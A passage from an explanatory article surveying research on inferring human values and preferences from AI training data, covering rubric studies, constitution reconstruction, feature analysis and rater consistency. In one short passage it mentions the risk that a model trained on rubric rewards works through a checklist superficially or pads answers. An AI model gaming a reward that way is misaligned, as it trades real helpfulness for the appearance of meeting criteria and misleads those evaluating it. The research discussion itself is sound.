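GPT-5-Chat met two of the four criteria for this prompt, scoring 0.5, and GPT-5-Thinking met all four. GPT-5-Chat received credit for affirming same-sex relationships, although its answer left the family's belief as a blank for the parent to fill in. Without that credit, it would have scored 0.25. With only four criteria, a single doubtful judgement can change the score considerably.

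### How well the criteria predict choices

Participants wrote their criteria after reading the original answers, so a fair test of the criteria requires new answers. For 140 prompts, Hitzig and colleagues had a language model rewrite the crowd's favourite answer in two ways. One rewrite incorporated up to three criteria from the full rubric, and the other was revised the same number of times for general helpfulness and clarity. Then 982 people ranked the original answer and the two rewrites. Of these people, 685 had taken part in the first study, and 297 were new participants from 31 countries.

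For both rubrics and both groups of participants, the higher-scoring answer won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. When the team combined the participants' rankings into one order for each prompt, the full rubric's scores matched that order on 75% of pairs, and the core rubric's on 76%.

These results are compatible because individuals often disagree with the crowd. Suppose every pair of answers splits people 72 to 28, and a rubric picks the crowd's favourite in 75% of pairs. The rubric will match individual choices 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61% of the time. Even a rubric that always picked the crowd's favourite would match only 72%. Small differences in score predicted the winner poorly, and larger ones predicted it more reliably.

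The published figures pool all the comparisons among the three answers. When a rewrite beat the original, it may have won because revision made it better in general. Comparing the two rewrites is more informative, since they went through the same number of revisions.

On the original four answers, the full rubric matched only 61% of the crowd's ordering and the core rubric 58%, even though participants could see those answers when they wrote the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare, partly because the original ones varied more in their scores. The original answers were also written to express different opinions, whereas all three in the new study were versions of one popular answer. The criteria may better predict which version of an answer people prefer than which of several opposing views they favour. If so, the 75% overstates how well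 the criteria would work on prompts where people's values conflict.

### Reasons as training data

In ordinary preference training, two raters who choose answer B for different reasons teach a model the same thing. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model, uses the Bradley-Terry formula but calculates each answer's score from how much more likely the tuned model is to write it than the original model was. Developers can add a reason as something else for the model to predict:

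loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) + γ × [−ln P(reason | prompt, answers, choice)]

The weight γ sets how much the reason counts. If one rater cited fairness between siblings and another cited clear writing, the added term trains the model to produce two different explanations. This is meant to also change which answers the model favours on new prompts, where the fairer answer may not be the clearer one.

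*Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) examines whether reasons make training more effective and how much their quality matters. Just and colleagues took 12,000 comparisons from each of two existing preference datasets, generated the reasons themselves, and ran experiments with DPO and a related method, ORPO, on four fairly small models. Because the raters didn't supply the reasons, such experiments can't show that a model has learned what the raters valued. Dey and colleagues had two people check a sample of their model-written rationales, but only for how well the rationales used the psychological theories.

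Bell and colleagues drew ten principles from reasons that people had written. They had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to these principles, then trained Mistral-7B on the revised answers. They trained it further with DPO on pairs of answers, using another model to judge which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. They did the same with the list from Inverse Constitutional AI and compared the two trained models on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained with their ten principles and 37% of answers from the other. The two models performed almost equally on tests of general knowledge and social bias.

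The large difference in harmful answers shows that the choice of principles can affect a model's behaviour. But it doesn't isolate the effect of raters' reasons, because the first list includes general statements from PRISM and an explicit warning against harmful information, while the second is mostly about clear and detailed writing.

A developer could also use a rubric directly as a reward, giving a response credit for each criterion it satisfies. Hitzig and colleagues suggest controlled training experiments with CoVal but warn that a model could learn to work through a checklist superficially or write too much. Satisfying a full rubric would often require an overly long answer.

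### Reasons made up afterwards

People may give sensible reasons that played no part in their choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding a real opinion or formed their preferences on the spot. People who can make up a preference when asked can also make up a reason for it. CoVal's participants ranked the answers before they rated any criteria, so the criteria could be justifications for rankings made on a whim. The six ready-made criteria may also have suggested reasons that participants wouldn't have thought of, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge.

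CoVal's predictive results are evidence that the reasons aren't arbitrary. If they were, the rubrics should have done no better than chance on new answers, especially with people who had never seen the criteria. But a criterion can predict choices without being the reason for the rater's original choice. A rater might choose an answer because it is long and then write "give practical steps". Longer answers usually contain more steps, so the criterion would still predict other people's choices.

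A stricter test would check whether a person's own criteria predict that person's later choices better than someone else's criteria do. The study collected much of the data for this test, because the 685 returning participants ranked new answers to prompts they had already seen. But the published results use only the pooled rubrics.

Researchers can also ask people for their values before they write an answer. Yao and colleagues did this for Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked a question they considered realistic and important in their culture, chose and ranked the values that should guide the answer, and then wrote the answer. A language model judged that 95.3% of the answers fitted the chosen values, and 34.9% clearly followed the ranking as well. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing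 the answer, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%.

The ranking therefore contains some information, but most answers were compatible with either order. Participants ranked the values before writing their answers, so the values can't be after-the-fact justifications. But participants were also told to let those values guide their answers, so the two should match, and a match doesn't show that the same values would guide their choices when nobody had asked about them.

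Which values people prioritize also depends on the question. In Re³Culture, participants put more weight on conformity than on independence (Schwartz's self-direction) for questions about law and social justice, but did the opposite for personal life choices. Their answers to a general Schwartz questionnaire predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a particular situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even sincere statements about their general values may therefore be poor evidence of why people made a particular choice.

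Yao and colleagues also had participants do the task twice, once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected. The two sets of values were similar but not the same. Unless the instructions specify which view to give, a rater may give a reason others would find respectable instead of their own.

The objection applies more to explanations than to criteria. Someone who writes "I chose B because it was fair" makes a claim about what caused their choice, and that claim could be false. A rating of +8 for "warn about the legal risks" states what the rater wants from an answer, and they can mean it even if they ranked the original four answers carelessly. Developers can use such criteria to learn what people want from future models, but the criteria are weaker evidence of why raters made the choices already in a dataset.

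## Principles and features inferred from the choices

When raters gave no reasons, researchers have to infer them from the choices. Value profiles describe one rater at a time. Other methods describe a whole dataset, an online community or the rule a rater uses to decide what is unsafe.

### From choices to a constitution

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with raters' choices and search for the constitution c that best reproduces them:

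maximise over c: agreement(raters' choices, choices of a model that follows c), with at most n principles in c

Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two choices match. Without the limit n on the number of principles, a list could have a separate principle for every comparison and match all the choices without explaining any of them.

The search has five steps:

1. A language model receives one comparison and the rater's choice, and proposes several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
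2. Software groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It picks one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons. It records which response the principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
5. Software drops principles that apply to less than 10% of comparisons or are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

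Suppose the method tests four principles on 20 comparisons of family advice, including the rent example, and may keep only one.

| Candidate principle | Right | Wrong | Not relevant | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that encourages independence | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Prefer the shorter answer | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Prefer the answer that mentions siblings | 1 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
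| Prefer the answer that stresses family duty | 3 | 7 | 10 | −4 |

The method drops the principle about siblings because it applies to only 5% of the comparisons, and the one about family duty because it is usually wrong. It then keeps the principle about independence because that principle has the highest score.

Findeis and colleagues test the finished constitution by having a language model judge use it to choose between responses. They first tried this on invented data that followed three known rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often closely matched these rules and made the judge's choices more accurate.

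A constitution is harder to test on real preferences because the judge may already share them. AlpacaEval contains 648 comparisons, each judged by four people, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on most of them without a constitution. The team therefore reversed all the choices. With a constitution derived from 65 reversed comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in another 65, compared with 27% without one. With 324 comparisons in each set, the figures were 61% and 34%.

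The constitutions clearly changed what the judge chose. But a judge that matches 27% of reversed choices would match 73% if it gave the opposite of each verdict, so a single instruction to pick the worse answer might have done better than the constitution. That instruction would fail on unreversed data, while the constitutions adapted to both versions. The test therefore shows that the method can detect a reversed preference, but it is weaker evidence that the method can identify particular values.

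When the team skipped testing and filtering the principles, accuracy fell on every dataset in the comparison, and the constitutions for reversed preferences did no better than chance. A language model's first guesses about why someone chose a response are therefore unreliable, even when they sound plausible.

The team also applied the method to two groups of PRISM participants from different regions of birth. One group had ranked the model Mistral-7B unusually high, and the other had ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The constitutions suggested that the first group liked concise answers and the second wanted more detailed descriptions. However, the team had only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, and tested each constitution on the same comparisons that had produced it. The constitutions are therefore only possible explanations of the groups' choices and may not predict new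 ones. Findeis and colleagues warn that someone could pick whichever explanation supports a prejudice about a group.

### Principles without a rule for combining them

Even an accurate list of principles may not settle a choice. Suppose a constitution favours answers that encourage independence, support family members and give a specific plan. In the rent example, independence and the specific plan favour charging rent, while family support favours the free stay. A majority vote among the principles selects the rent answer, but a judge that gives family support more weight could select the free stay. Both answers are consistent with the constitution because it contains no weights.

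*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The team, which includes two developers of the original method, compared that method with a refined version, ICAI+, using six language models on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. ICAI+ tries each candidate principle on up to 100 comparisons. In most runs, it dropped principles that were right less than 55% of the time. If a principle was right 55 to 65% of the time, a language model rewrote it using examples of where it had worked and failed. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations of model and dataset, except for the last two rows, which average over pairs of models.

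| Measure, on new comparisons | Original | Refined |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's choices match the raters' | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote among principles matches the raters' choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Judge and majority vote match each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models agree on which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave different answers on more than a quarter of the comparisons. Part of the judge's accuracy must therefore come from standards that aren't in the constitution. The refined principles raised the judge's accuracy by only one point, which is within the margin of error, but they raised the majority vote's accuracy more, almost to the judge's level. That gain is useful for an audit because anyone can trace a majority verdict back to the principles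 that produced it.

Refinement did little to make different models interpret a principle in the same way, but some of their disagreement is noise. When one model applied the same original principles twice, its two votes matched only 80.5% of the time. With two different models, the match rate fell to 72.2%, so about 70% of the disagreement between models would probably have occurred with a single model.

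The quality of individual principles is also hard to measure. With DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, the original method's 30 selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training comparisons but 59% on new ones. The median principle had applied to only about two of the 520 training comparisons (0.4%). A principle that is right both times has perfect accuracy, but two cases are little reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. The original procedure's 10% threshold would have excluded most of these principles. Clifford's team instead chose the set that gave the most accurate majority vote on the training data.

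### Features learned before they are named

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for differences between the paired responses, whether or not raters cared about them, instead of starting by asking a language model why a response won.

An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few of its 32 features:

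embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂, with about four of the z's not zero

Each d is a feature's direction in the embedding, and each z is the strength of that feature in one pair. z is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Because the network can use only about four features per pair, each one tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as emoji use.

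To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller version of GPT-5 then uses only this description to decide which response it fits better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature if these decisions correlate significantly with the feature's z values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed this test.

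Only then do the raters' choices come in. For each feature, a regression estimates how it relates to the chance of winning when length is held fixed:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γ × difference in word count)))

A positive β means that raters tended to choose the response with more of the feature.

The researchers analysed seven datasets after removing non-English prompts and questions with an objectively correct answer. For the five they discuss in most detail, they compared predictions from the features with those from a reward model trained on the same choices. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Averaged across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings.

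The results behind these averages vary widely. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. The features found for HH-RLHF therefore leave out most of what made its raters' choices predictable. One likely reason is that the features come from the responses alone, while the quality of a response often depends on the prompt.

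### What raters favoured in different datasets

The features show that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Both projects had asked people to start conversations about their values, so the contrast probably comes from how each project generated its responses. The table shows how some features changed a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points.

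| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
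| Reddit votes | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these patterns also appear in the other method's results. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle that a response should put neutrality before information. This principle matched 58.0% of the choices it applied to in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Two different methods therefore indicate that PRISM's participants liked neutral answers more than Chatbot Arena's visitors did.

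The largest effect on LMArena was visitors' preference against refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the other, which often contained unsafe content. HH-RLHF's raters apparently had the opposite preference. But Anthropic had asked raters to pick out the worse response for its harmlessness data, while LMArena's visitors could vote for whatever they liked. The difference may be due as much to the task as to the two groups' values.

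Movva and colleagues reversed the choice in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on the other parts of the test, such as mathematics, did not fall noticeably. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how much safer a chatbot tuned with that model would be.

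This relabelling replaces the visitors' judgement with the researchers'. In Coyne's terms, it treats ratings as an extension of the developer's own view. A developer can defend this more easily for bomb-making instructions than for the other preference the paper flags as potentially unsafe, a dislike of responses that avoid sexual descriptions (−14 points).

The 34-point drop for sustainability shows how a feature can be misleading. When the researchers read the responses, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. Someone who wants a restaurant in Barcelona may reject an answer about organic ingredients and still care about the climate. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to score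 sustainability low even when a user asks about it.

Values played some part in raters' choices. The effect of sustainability differed significantly with raters' politics, and the effect of recommending "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" differed by country. But individual raters differed most on formatting. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

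### Rules for single raters

A description of a whole dataset can hide the fact that its raters followed different rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead fit a small model to each rater's safety labels, which they call an annotator policy model. It first converts a text into a list of the concepts present, such as weapons, and then applies a rule to them. One kind of rule has this form:

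unsafe if (concept 1 and concept 2) or (concept 3) or …; otherwise safe

The concepts are meant to record only what a text contains, leaving any judgement about it to the rater's rule. The default is "safe", and a concept can only count towards "unsafe". This prevents absurd rules, such as one that labels a text safe because it mentions food. However, the model also cannot directly represent a rater who excuses a slur because the text quotes it for teaching.

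The team applied the method to a version of DICES with 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people. They compared the rule for each rater with a rule fitted to experts' labels, and found three patterns among raters who called a conversation unsafe when the experts called it safe:

- Some flagged conversations in which the user wrote something harmful but the chatbot responded safely.
- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
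- Some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a mistake, because the task was to judge the chatbot's response and not the user's message. They attribute the other two to unclear guidelines. These interpretations are reasonable, but the labels can't confirm them. A rater who flags a polite reply to a racist remark may have misread the task, or may believe that politeness towards racism is harmful. The same rule would describe both raters, although a developer should retrain the first and take the second's view into account. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what raters disagree about but not why.

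The team also fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The rule for millennials combined the concepts of a false claim presented as fact, a kind reply and a change of subject.

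A rule that requires three concepts at once may apply to very few of the 350 conversations. The team checked that the rules unique to a group tended to apply where that group disagreed with others, but apparently used the same conversations they had used to learn the rules. Another set of conversations would be needed to show that millennials generally object to gentle deflection.

Most groups had rules for conversations that they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling's team suggests adding these rules to the majority's rule so that a filter would cover every group's objections. Adding rules could only make the filter stricter, so it wouldn't help a group that considers less content unsafe than the majority does.

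### Attributes that communities reward

Online votes also record choices without reasons. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict which of two Reddit comments received more net votes and to describe what each community rewards. The researchers fixed 19 attributes in advance. Nine concern style and manners, such as humour, politeness and empathy, and the other ten are Schwartz's values.

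A large language model rewrites comments to contain more or less of one attribute while keeping the message and the other attributes the same. The researchers use these rewrites to train a small model for each attribute, with the same kind of loss as a reward model. A larger preference model then combines information from all 19 small models with the text of the comment. It gives each attribute a weight, and the average weights in a community form that community's profile.

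Across 45 communities, this approach's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's. The researchers trained their model on Reddit votes but only prompted GPT-4o, so the attributes don't account for all of the difference. In the profiles, scholarly communities gave weight to verbosity and stimulation, support communities to empathy, and communities focused on conflict to sarcasm and directness.

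The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so on their own they measure how much an attribute matters to a community but not whether the community likes it. In a human evaluation, though, attributes with high weights correlated positively with what communities preferred, while those with low weights had correlations near zero. Even so, a high weight for Schwartz's "stimulation" in a scholarly forum may mean only that readers reward interesting answers, not that they value excitement in life.

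### Several explanations for the same choices

Clifford and colleagues show most clearly that good predictions don't identify a single explanation. They ran the original method on PRISM with two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini, and selected these runs because their accuracy was so similar, with the constitutions matching 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. DeepSeek's first ten principles included understanding the user's concern, attention to relationships and personal fulfilment. GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more, detailed cleaning steps and practical advice on cash flow. A reader might conclude from the first list that PRISM's participants valued empathy, and from the second that they wanted practical help.

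The two constitutions could lead to different choices despite their equal accuracy. They could disagree on almost no comparisons, or on as many as 68% if each were wrong only where the other was right. Some of their shared accuracy may come from the judges' training. Running each judge without a constitution, or with one derived from unrelated data, would show how much the principles add.

A principle about a value can also match choices that raters made because of a superficial feature. Suppose raters care only about length and choose the longer answer 70% of the time, and the longer answer puts more emphasis on independence in 80% of pairs. A principle that favours independence will then match 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of choices. The mistake shows up only in the 20% of pairs where the shorter answer emphasises independence more, where the principle matches 30% of choices.

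Findeis and colleagues found that a principle favouring overly long answers applied to about 97% of comparisons in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, and matched around 57% of the choices. Movva's team reduced this risk by holding length fixed in their regressions, but this can also remove part of a real preference if, for example, raters value thoroughness and thorough answers are longer. Relevance, like word count, can also be a stand-in, as the sustainability example showed.

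A separate problem is that none of the words in the description come from the raters. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model proposes the principles. GPT-4o supplied concepts for the annotator policy models, and researchers chose the 19 attributes in PrefPalette. Movva's features exist as numbers before they have names, which limits the influence of any one vocabulary, but two models from the same company named them and checked the names. If both models label cautious advice "authority-respecting" when raters would have called it sensible, the check will not detect the mismatch.

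The best available check on the feature descriptions is to compare them with raters' own explanations. Movva and colleagues took 5,000 comparisons from Community Alignment for which raters had explained their choice, and asked GPT-5 whether each explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. GPT-5 found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The method had not used these explanations, so the gap is good evidence that many features correspond to things raters noticed. The high rate for random features also shows that general descriptions can easily seem to fit.

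The papers ran different checks, and no single one rules out all three problems.

| Work | Checks on accuracy | Checks on rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | New comparisons from AlpacaEval; recovery of invented rules | Measured how well length and list format predict choices |
| Clifford and colleagues | New comparisons from three datasets | Compared judges with majority votes, six models with one another, and two equally accurate constitutions |
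| Movva and colleagues | Names tested on other pairs; raters' explanations; ratings by three outside researchers | Held length fixed; repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and another random start |
| Oesterling and colleagues | Labels from five language models and two published datasets; recovery of two planted rules | Edited texts to remove the concepts behind an "unsafe" label |
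| Li and colleagues | Votes in 45 communities, including later ones; human check of the weights | Trained on rewrites that change one attribute at a time |

Movva's team found broadly similar features in both repeat analyses. They also compared their ten strongest features in each of five datasets with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. None of the principles covered the LMArena votes against refusals. Even so, the predictors found by either method could be stand-ins for whatever actually drove the choices.

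Oesterling's test with planted rules is more direct, because the right answer was known. The team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules correctly reflected the difference. Human raters are unlikely to differ so neatly. When language models and published datasets supplied the labels, the fitted rules matched 71 to 91% of the labels but flagged only 47 to 88% of the texts labelled unsafe. Those tests did not include the DICES raters whose values the paper later discusses.

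Researchers who want to choose between two explanations need comparisons for which the explanations predict opposite choices. For the two PRISM constitutions, they could write one answer that shows understanding of the user's worry and another of equal length and the same format that gives practical steps, then ask the same participants to choose. If only one constitution predicted those choices, the evidence would favour it. The test would work only if participants answered consistently, because choices that changed each time would support neither constitution.

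## Whether raters' answers are stable preferences

Every method of inferring values from choices assumes that raters have preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same questions at different times. On several political issues the answers were only weakly related, which suggested that many respondents had no real opinion and answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this also happens in preference data, and that developers should therefore check whether raters' answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

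### From non-attitudes to settled views

They place raters' answers on a spectrum according to how much each reveals about the rater's values. Their examples come from PRISM, where some participants scored the same model response to the same prompt more than once, on a scale up to 100.

| Kind of answer | What the rater does | One person's scores for the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a view | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" |
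| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot, from whatever comes to mind | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Cares about the question but hasn't made up their mind | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person |

A rater with a settled preference would give the same reply similar scores each time. Some inconsistent scores come from mistakes in using the form, so they don't show that a preference is unsettled. One participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to the same reply, which only repeated the prompt, probably because they didn't read it properly one of those times.

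Survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the pattern of answers, as you would expect if many people answer without having a view. Research on constructed preferences shows that people may choose A over B but then give B the higher score, and that they react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Such preferences still contain some information. In the rent example, a rater might think of family duty one day and self-reliance the next, and be sincere both times. If they chose the free stay 75% of the time, a developer could reasonably treat that as a weak preference.

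### Similar prompts, different scores

Researchers can find out where an answer belongs on the spectrum by repeating the question later, rewording it or reversing the order of the responses. They can also use different items that concern the same value. PRISM and PluriHarms weren't designed with such checks, so Ghafouri's team searched both datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of 15 points or more between those ratings as inconsistent.

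PRISM reports 683 such pairs, of which 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. But the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, participants may have given different scores because they were scoring different answers.

The team then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four mistakes and one genuine but unsettled preference. Eighteen cases concerned greetings, thanks and other pleasantries, all of which the team classified as non-attitudes. Only four concerned a contested value, and the team classified none of those as non-attitudes. So some people score pleasantries inconsistently, but we can learn little from four cases about how stable people's values are. Because the team looked only at inconsistent scores, we also can't tell from the 44 cases how often people scored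 an identical answer consistently.

PluriHarms offers a test of whether rewording a prompt changes raters' scores. The team found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On these three pairs, 70.8% of raters' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

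That example is ambiguous evidence of instability. The average score was 79.6 for the first wording and 64.7 for the second, so raters as a group apparently saw a difference that the one researcher who compared the prompts did not. The other technical pair, about reverse-engineering an app, is better evidence. In that pair, 22.2% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), so the changes had no common direction.

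### Whether filtering removes noise or leniency

For their filtering experiment, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure, the inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores for one type of harm / variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were picked at random

They interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it can be high for a careful rater. Suppose two raters both have an expected variance of 900. One scores five prompts about privacy 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, which gives a ratio of about 0.02. The other scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which gives a ratio of about 1.1. The second rater may be distinguishing between mild and serious invasions of privacy, and might give the same five scores a week later. Li and colleagues generated the prompts at graded levels of severity,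 so some variation within a type of harm is reasonable.

Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.19 points as the shift that filtering causes.

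They also report that filtering changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The paper doesn't give the total behind the 18.6%. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, 17 prompts would be 11.3% of them. Splitting the raters at random would also change some verdicts, especially for prompts near the middle of the scale, but the team doesn't report how many.

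The filter may have removed noise. Careless scores tend to average near the middle of the scale, so inconsistent raters would look lenient if careful raters mostly scored above 50. But a rater who sincerely considers most prompts harmless and a few very harmful could also have a high ratio, and the filter would then remove a lenient view.

The team found that among 97 raters, no demographic, political or psychological trait predicted the ratio at the 5% significance level. The filter is therefore unlikely to remove one demographic group in large numbers. However, such traits barely predicted the same raters' harm ratings either, so the filter could still remove people who share a view of harm. The inconsistent raters were clearly more lenient, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and a rater's average harm score.

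The same analysis suggests that inconsistency depends more on the type of harm than on the rater. Differences between types of harm accounted for about 51% of the variance left in the ratio, and differences between raters for about 11%. So even if the ratio does measure noise, removing raters would do little about the main source of that noise.

### Asking the same person again

A more direct test is to have the same person judge the same item twice. Researchers seldom do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that report such a test, out of more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing.

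In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 58.6% of comparisons, but there were only 29 of these.

If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Leaving ties aside, a match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, a fairly reliable preference. But the rate would also be 68% if 36% of the choices were settled and the other 64% were coin tosses (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68). We therefore can't tell from the overall rate whether raters have weak preferences throughout or a mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes.

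Judgements that depend less on taste may be more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a delay and in reverse order, their scores changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

When raters change their answers, the change can reflect a shift in how they judge the material rather than noise. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one community member rescored images after six months, with moderate agreement (weighted kappa 0.54). The researchers attribute the changes to the person's growing sensitivity to errors in how the images represented the community. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.68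 with each other but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores, apparently because they had come to understand the task in a similar way.

### Stable habits of explanation

Raters can have stable habits even if their individual answers are unreliable. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who had labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained each label. The main task was to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

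The team converted each label and explanation into an embedding, removed the part that reflected the sentence pair being labeled, and trained a classifier to predict who had written it. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations by the same person. Averaging cancels out what is particular to each sentence pair and leaves the person's habits, such as writing at length, hedging or checking for unsupported information.

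The analysis found stability across different items, but it didn't compare two labels by the same person for the same pair. Someone with a very recognisable way of explaining might still choose a different label for the same pair on another day. The task also has little to do with values.

When Chen and colleagues trained language models to imitate each rater, more recognisable explanations didn't always come with more accurate labels. One method contrasted a rater's explanations with other people's explanations for the same label. With Qwen3, it raised a classifier's confidence in the intended rater from 0.845 to 0.867, but the share of correctly predicted labels fell from 63.8% to 62.7%.

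### How many raters and items

When a developer wants to show that one model matches human ratings better than another, the number of ratings needed depends partly on whether the same people rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters.

They simulated a good model by resampling real ratings, and a worse one by also changing 30% of its ratings at random. In one version, they drew raters separately for each item, ignoring that the same person rates many items. In the other, they kept the same raters across all the items in DICES, or across a batch of comments in a toxicity dataset. The table shows the fewest ratings needed to reliably identify the better model, and the number of raters per item that worked best with that many ratings.

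| Dataset and measure | Ratings needed: separate / same raters | Raters per item: separate / same raters |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, share of raters choosing each label | 1,000 / 1,000 | 40 / 100 |
| DICES, majority label | 5,000 / 5,000 | 40 / 40 |
| Toxicity, share of raters choosing each label | 500 / 1,000 | 9 / 20 |
| Toxicity, majority label | 500 / 2,500 | 1 / 1 |

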